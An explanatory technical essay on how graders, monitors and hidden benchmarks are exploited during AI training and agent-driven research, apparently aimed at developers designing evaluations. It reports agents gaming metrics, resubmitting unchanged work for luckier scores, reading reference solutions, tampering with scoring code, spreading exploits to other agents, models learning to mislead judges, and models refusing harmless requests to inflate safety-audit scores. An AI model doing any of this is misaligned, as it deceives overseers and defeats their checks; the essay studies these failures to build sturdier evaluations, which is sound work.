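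The winners behaved better than the untrained models in almost every audit, including the audits of larger models. Picking the best of about 150 noisy results biased each winner's search score upward, but not its audit score. But Claude models did the research, ran the audits and judged them, so a blind spot common to Claude models could still have affected both the methods and the audits.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer account of the study, gives an example of a search with a single grader. One team worked on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, and received scores from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%).

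Even with several benchmarks, the last part of the search brought little improvement. For two of the ten behaviours, the researchers audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Lower audit scores are better.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| The winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

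Nearly all the improvement came in the first half of the climb. In the second half, the agents may have been fitting peculiarities of the benchmarks, or real progress may have become too slow for so few audits to detect. The researchers leave the question open.

### How a check turns into a target

A checking grader can't distort a run if developers read its verdicts only afterwards. The risk grows as its verdicts gain consequences.

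Using the checking grader only to stop a run or choose a checkpoint reveals just a few bits about it. This is fairly safe, because an exploit of that grader could be selected only if training against another grader had happened to produce it.

Repairs carry more risk. Suppose that of every 100 training runs, 20 produce an honest model, 60 produce one with an exploit that the check catches and 20 produce one with an exploit that it misses. A developer who trains once will be falsely reassured 20% of the time. A developer who discards every failure and retrains until a model passes will end up with an exploit half the time. That is better than 80% without a check, but the developer learns nothing from the failed runs about the exploits that the check misses. A repair that removes the cause of an exploit makes honest models more common, but one that only suppresses what the check detects may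 not.

A check becomes a target when outputs that fool it are more likely to survive and the search builds on the survivors. This can happen even with a pass/fail rule. In the Anthropic experiment, a rule rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, allowing for sampling error. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the rule could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. Nothing steered the search away from damage that the rule let through. All ten winning methods scored lower on IFEval than the untrained models, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If these changes were independent noise, all ten would be negative about once in a thousand experiments.

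In further experiments, Petri itself supplied the search score. Twelve agents worked for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The researchers had set a rule in advance to reject submissions that refused too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission, at 48.0, broke this rule, and the best submission that passed scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 had broken the rule. With a 72-billion-parameter model, every rejected submission that outscored the winner had broken it too, and the winner's refusal rating was within the limit by 0.001.

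A model can exploit a safety audit by refusing harmless requests. The researchers caught this exploit because they had expected it, but they would have had no rule against one they hadn't thought of. Petri also could no longer serve as an independent check on these models, because the search had been optimising their Petri scores. The same problem affects the result in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

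### Monitors that change the reward

In reinforcement learning, the result of a check can directly change the reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with flawed rewards and added a monitor to look for reward hacking. The monitor was either a judge model that read the output or a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. When the monitor flagged an attempt, the training system either subtracted a penalty from the reward or left the attempt out of the update.

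On coding tasks, simple penalties gave little protection, and most runs still ended in reward hacking. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. The researchers also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these artificial monitors worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors gave the model no pattern to learn.

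Small or rare penalties failed to stop the hacking. Larger ones suppressed it more often, but made avoiding the monitor a bigger part of what the model was learning. Screening gave a weaker signal than penalties. Screening with probes kept the model from shifting its internal activity to escape detection, though the model could still hack in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with judges brought no benefit. Attempts that slip past a screen stay in the training batch, so training still reinforces them.

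The most important result for reserved graders is that judges lost accuracy even when they took no part in training. In three runs, the judge used as a monitor during training lost 43% of its accuracy. Wong and colleagues tested three other judges on the same outputs, and those lost between 30% and 34%. The margins of error are wide, but the model had apparently learned habits that mislead judges in general. Keeping a judge out of training protects it only from exploits of weaknesses it doesn't share with the judge used in training.

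Including monitors in the reward can still help. The researchers switched to more capable judges, more sensitive alarms and easier tasks at the same time. On medical questions, these changes reduced hacking to about the level of a model trained without the flaw in the reward. On a biography-writing task, an improved judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, but an improved probe cut it by only 9.

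### Averaging, rotating and reserving graders

A developer with three graders could average their scores, use a different one each time or keep one out of the loop. Suppose the graders are pass/fail judges and the model finds an exploit that carries no penalty.

| Use of three judges | Exploit that fools one judge | Exploit that fools all three |
|---|---|---|
| Average all three | earns a third of a point | earns a full point, unnoticed |
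| Pick one at random | earns a third of a point on average | earns a full point, unnoticed |
| Require all three to agree | earns nothing | earns a full point, unnoticed |
| Average two, reserve one | earns half a point if it fools a training judge, and the reserved judge objects | earns a full point, unnoticed |

Averaging the judges' scores can protect less than the table suggests. If half the answers in a GRPO group of 16 use an exploit that fools one of the three judges, and all the answers would otherwise score the same, averaging gives the exploiting answers a reward a third of a point higher than the rest. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives them an advantage of +1 and the rest −1, the same as if the exploit had fooled all three judges. If a random judge marks each group instead, the advantages are ±1 in a third of the groups and zero in the others. Rotation therefore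 cuts the pressure towards the exploit to a third of what it is under averaging. The difference is smaller when the answers also vary in other ways.

In agent search, rotating judges can help an exploit succeed. An agent that keeps its highest score can resubmit the same work until it draws the judge that the exploit fools, and it has an 87% chance of doing so within five submissions. In the Anthropic experiment, monitoring caught 39 attempts at cheating, and in 26 of them the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. A developer who rotates judges in a search should assign one judge to each submission and return the same result if the work comes back unchanged.

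Requiring all judges to agree removes the reward for any exploit that at least one of them can detect, but it also causes more good work to fail. If three judges each wrongly reject 5% of correct answers and their errors are independent, 14% of correct answers lose their reward. Rejecting good work usually does less damage than rewarding bad work. But if every judge is in the loop, none is left outside it to detect an exploit that fools them all.

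Keeping some judges out of training loses little of the training signal when the judges are as similar as Kohli's nine. Five of them were worth 1.96 votes on average, compared with 2.18 for all nine, so a developer could reserve four and lose about 0.2 votes. But the same similarity makes the four reserved judges a weaker check. A developer would do better to reserve a different kind of evidence, such as tests that combine features, a comparison without the rubric, or an expert's audit of a few accepted answers. Once a developer repairs the training reward to satisfy a reserved grader, the next run needs a different one.

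## Information that reaches the optimiser outside the score

A reserved grader is a good check only while the optimiser learns nothing about it outside the score. Every guarantee for a hidden data set depends on a similar condition. Counting transcripts, adding noise and drawing random subsamples all limit what the optimiser can learn from the grader's answers, but the proofs assume that it has no other information about the hidden items.

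If the optimiser receives k one-bit answers and L more bits by another path, it can end with any of 2^(k+L) submissions instead of 2^k. Each extra bit adds about 139 to the number of hidden items needed to guarantee accuracy to within 5 points. A developer who knows L can allow for it, but most leaks come from paths nobody was measuring.

### Answers within an agent's reach

An agent that opens a file of 4,000 yes/no labels gets up to 4,000 bits at once, the most it could learn from 4,000 pass/fail verdicts from the grader. In software tasks, the exposed file is often a reference solution that the benchmark's makers left in the project's version history.

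Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used judge models to examine 3,810 successful attempts on five agent benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. The most common method was reading the reference solution. The researchers don't credit the fall to better alignment, because the agents' access to version history and the internet differed between runs. Agents can also find answers online. NIST reports that a model's performance dropped by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

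Closing such a leak can be difficult because the same information may be available elsewhere. In one task, a repair stopped agents from retrieving the hidden test through the version history, and repeating the original exploit failed, but another copy of the test was still readable and one of seven new attempts found it. In another task, three models had downloaded the same robot description from different repositories, so blocking one address would not have been enough. After the researchers cut off the network, only one of nine new attempts passed, with three attempts per model.

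### Protecting the scoring code and the test data

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) separates two ways an agent can compromise an evaluation. Evaluator tampering means changing the code that computes or reports the score. Train/test leakage means using held-out data during training, which gives the optimiser hidden information. Tampering requires no such information and instead breaks the assumption that the score comes from the grader the developer wrote.

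Their benchmark, published in March 2026, has three machine-learning tasks: assessing credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each task ran under four access conditions. Scripted attackers attempted both kinds of compromise in every episode, while ordinary agents were told only to improve the metric.

| Access condition | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary agents' episodes compromised |
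|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring protected | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the compromises by ordinary agents were tampering, and the logs contain no attempts to read test data. But the logging could miss reads by a separate process, so this is weaker evidence that the data went unread than if the file had been blocked. The 50% rate combines two types of agent, and Atinafu and Cohen don't give separate figures, so one type might have tampered every time and the other never. Both language models were small and old by 2026 standards, so we can infer little about current agents from the rates.

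Protecting the scoring code increased the median running time of ordinary agents by about 25% to 31%. The two protections together added about 2% for a control agent that changed nothing.

### What a failure message reveals

Some information leaks in the same response as the verdict. Suppose a grader runs 100 hidden tests, each with a whole number from 0 to 999,999 as its correct output. The table gives the most information that one response from the grader can carry.

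| What the grader returns | Most bits per answer | Hidden items needed per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 139 |
| Number of tests passed | 6.7 | 920 |
| First failed test, with its expected output | 26.6 | 3,700 |
| Result of every test | 100 | 13,900 |

These are upper limits, and a message that repeats an earlier one adds no information. But if the message also shows the test's input, an agent could store each answer as it appeared and pass by its 101st submission, whereas the lookup program needed 10,000 submissions.

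Luo and colleagues found a task that disclosed the first six characters of the correct answer. An agent invented a constant that produced an answer starting with those characters, and the benchmark gave it credit. If the characters were hexadecimal, they carried only 24 bits of information.

Partial-pass counts are less sensitive to faulty tests than all-or-nothing verdicts. *X-Coder* uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward, and about 5.3% of its tests had a wrong expected output. With 20 tests and independent errors, a correct program would fail at least one test about 66% of the time. An all-or-nothing verdict would then reject the program, while the fraction would fall only slightly. A developer can reasonably choose the count for this reason, provided that it is counted as 6.7 bits in the budget and not as one.

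### Gaming the metric in Anthropic's research

Hiding the labels did not prevent metric-gaming in the automated weak-to-strong research that Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen and colleagues describe four kinds:

- selecting lucky random seeds
- recovering individual test labels from the scoring service
- using patterns in the data that happened to predict the labels, such as which model had written a piece of code
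- running code to find out whether it was correct, when the task was to learn this from a weak teacher

The first two depended on the scores, so a complete count of the information in the scores would cover them. The other two used the task materials and needed no answer from the grader. Methods based on patterns in the data also did well when the researchers tested them on a different distribution of questions, as one would expect from a flaw in the grader.

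None of the researchers had predicted these behaviours. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was around 10 over hundreds of hours of research. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the metric. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. It calls for evaluations that agents can't tamper with and for people to inspect the results and methods.

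The best remaining method scored 0.97 on the chat data used for the search, 0.94 on new mathematics data and 0.47 on new coding data. The scores on new data are good evidence that the method's success was not just an accident of one test set. This evidence is slightly weaker because the researchers allowed the method's settings to be retuned on the new data.

Wen and colleagues also patched the environment when they found a hack, and the agents then found new hacks. Like revised instructions, these patches carry information from the results to the optimiser. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a new 200-token instruction could carry up to about 3,300 bits, while a choice among eight fixes prepared before the run would carry at most 3 bits.

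### Shared notes and copied exploits

Wen and colleagues' nine agents shared findings through a forum and could download one another's code, which changes how to count their queries. Suppose nine agents each receive 50 one-bit answers. If they work separately and the developer keeps the best result, there are at most 9 × 2^50 possible outcomes, or about 53 bits. Before the allowance for 95% confidence, a 5-point guarantee then takes about 7,400 hidden items. If the agents share everything, any agent's work can depend on all 450 answers, and the requirement rises to about 62,000 items.

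When a search restarts from scratch, the grader's earlier answers affect the result only through the choice between the two runs. If the new run keeps the old notes, it also inherits every answer that shaped them. *EvoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry skills from one task to another, therefore withholds test answers and records of test attempts from the methods that build those skills. The methods see test questions only during the evaluation.

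Shared work can also spread exploits to agents that never discovered them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models against a test system that programs could bypass. They showed the models' passing programs as examples to other agents working on different tasks. After seeing three to ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 52% to 85% of its own programs, and GPT-5.5 in under 1%.

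However, when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the full failure message, it adopted an exploit in 14.5% of such tasks with three examples and 24.9% with ten. The experiment did not compare the full message with a plain "fail", and agents could retry, so the detail in the messages may not be the cause.

Hu and colleagues also work out when an exploit spreads through a chain of agents that learn from one another's passing programs. While exploits are still rare, their share of those programs is multiplied at each step by about

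R = k · θ / u

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it produces a successful exploit when exactly one example contains one, and u is its success rate when none does. With five examples, a θ of 10% and a u of 40%, R is 1.25 and the exploit spreads. If the tasks are easier and u is 80%, R is about 0.63 and honest solutions gradually replace the exploit. The formula assumes that agents choose examples at random and never invent the exploit themselves.

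A developer who caps each agent's submissions hasn't capped the overall search for exploits, because all the agents can use an exploit that one of them finds.

### Hidden tests in the training data

Counting transcripts starts from a fixed model, which makes sense only if its weights don't already depend on the hidden items. If those items were in the model's pretraining data, the score can be inflated before the first query.

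*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are pretrained but not further trained as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after answering. A test item counted as leaked only if the model then reproduced a different question that was not in its input, along with any answer options and the reference answer.

| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
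|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% leaked | 9.1% leaked |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% leaked | 0% leaked |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% leaked | 0.8% leaked |

Marking every leaked item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment probably overcorrects, since a model may be able to solve some of the questions it has memorised. It can also miss leaked items, since a model can remember an item without reciting it word for word. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites an experiment by Magar and Schwartz (2022) in which models used memorised answers more when they were larger and when the leaked items were repeated more often.

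Hidden tests for agents may have leaked as well. On nine of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included requirements that seemed to come only from the hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor. A judge model identified these cases, and some could be good guesses. In a separate probe, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that a hidden test checked in a music task, but harmony textbooks give such ranges too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites stronger evidence from Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), who edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and found that the model still followed the original rule.

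Not every benchmark shows such signs. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' passing test suites with the reference versions and found that the two typically shared only about 10% of their added lines. This low overlap makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but the comparison would not detect a remembered rule.

Test items written after the model's training would expose memorised answers, but they would not reveal whether the model had learned what graders of that kind tend to reward.

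### Beliefs about what the grader rewards

A model can act on a guess about its grader without sending a query. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that beliefs about its grader guide its behaviour. This is difficult to observe directly, because when the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model following the grader behaves the same as one following the developer.

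The researchers therefore made them disagree. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded compact list expressions in Python and users who preferred ordinary loops. For the other, they reversed the preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference. The measure is

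gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it − rate when they swap sides

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. To check the method, the researchers first trained separate versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader.

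They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed little. They also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
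|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. Training that rewarded exploits had a similar effect. In a simple coding test, the average gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat on unit tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

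The o3 result comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a zero gap on a new model would be hard to interpret. Fine-tuning may also change more than the intended belief, since both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before.

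Since the researchers supplied the beliefs, the study doesn't show how often models guess a real grader's preferences correctly, but it does show that a belief can change behaviour a great deal without any feedback from the grader. A good guess also means that a model needs less feedback to find an exploit. If the model gives the right strategy a probability of 1/8, it needs only 3 bits to confirm it, instead of the 10 needed to pick one strategy out of 1,000.

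### Keeping an information budget

A developer can measure what a grader reveals only if it runs where the agent can neither read nor change it, as in AIRA2's external scoring. The grader's answers also need a fixed format, because there is no useful upper limit on how much an error message of any length can reveal. Running time reveals information too if grading stops at the first failed test, because the agent can infer from a longer wait that its program got further. The service should therefore reply after a fixed delay.

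Every query goes into a log outside the sandbox, and a single record covers all the agents and runs that share information. Suppose nine agents with a common forum receive 100 verdicts each, and a restart that keeps the forum doubles the total to 1,800. Suppose the developer also sends 20 detailed failure messages, chooses among eight prepared fixes three times, and picks one of 40 solutions at the end.

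| Entry | Most bits |
|---|---|
| First run, 900 verdicts | 900 |
| Restart with the same forum, 900 verdicts | 900 |
| Extra detail in 20 failure messages | 512 |
| Three choices among eight fixes | 9 |
| Final choice among 40 solutions | 5 |
| Total | 2,326 |

A 5-point guarantee requires about 322,000 hidden items, before the allowance for confidence. Counting only one agent's 100 verdicts would have given a figure of 13,900.

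The account omits any path the developer has not listed. Luo and colleagues' repaired task passed the obvious test, a replay of the known exploit, and the remaining copy was discovered only when new agents tried the task. Before relying on a budget, a developer should have capable agents attempt the task and then review what they did, repeating this after each repair and whenever a stronger model joins the search.
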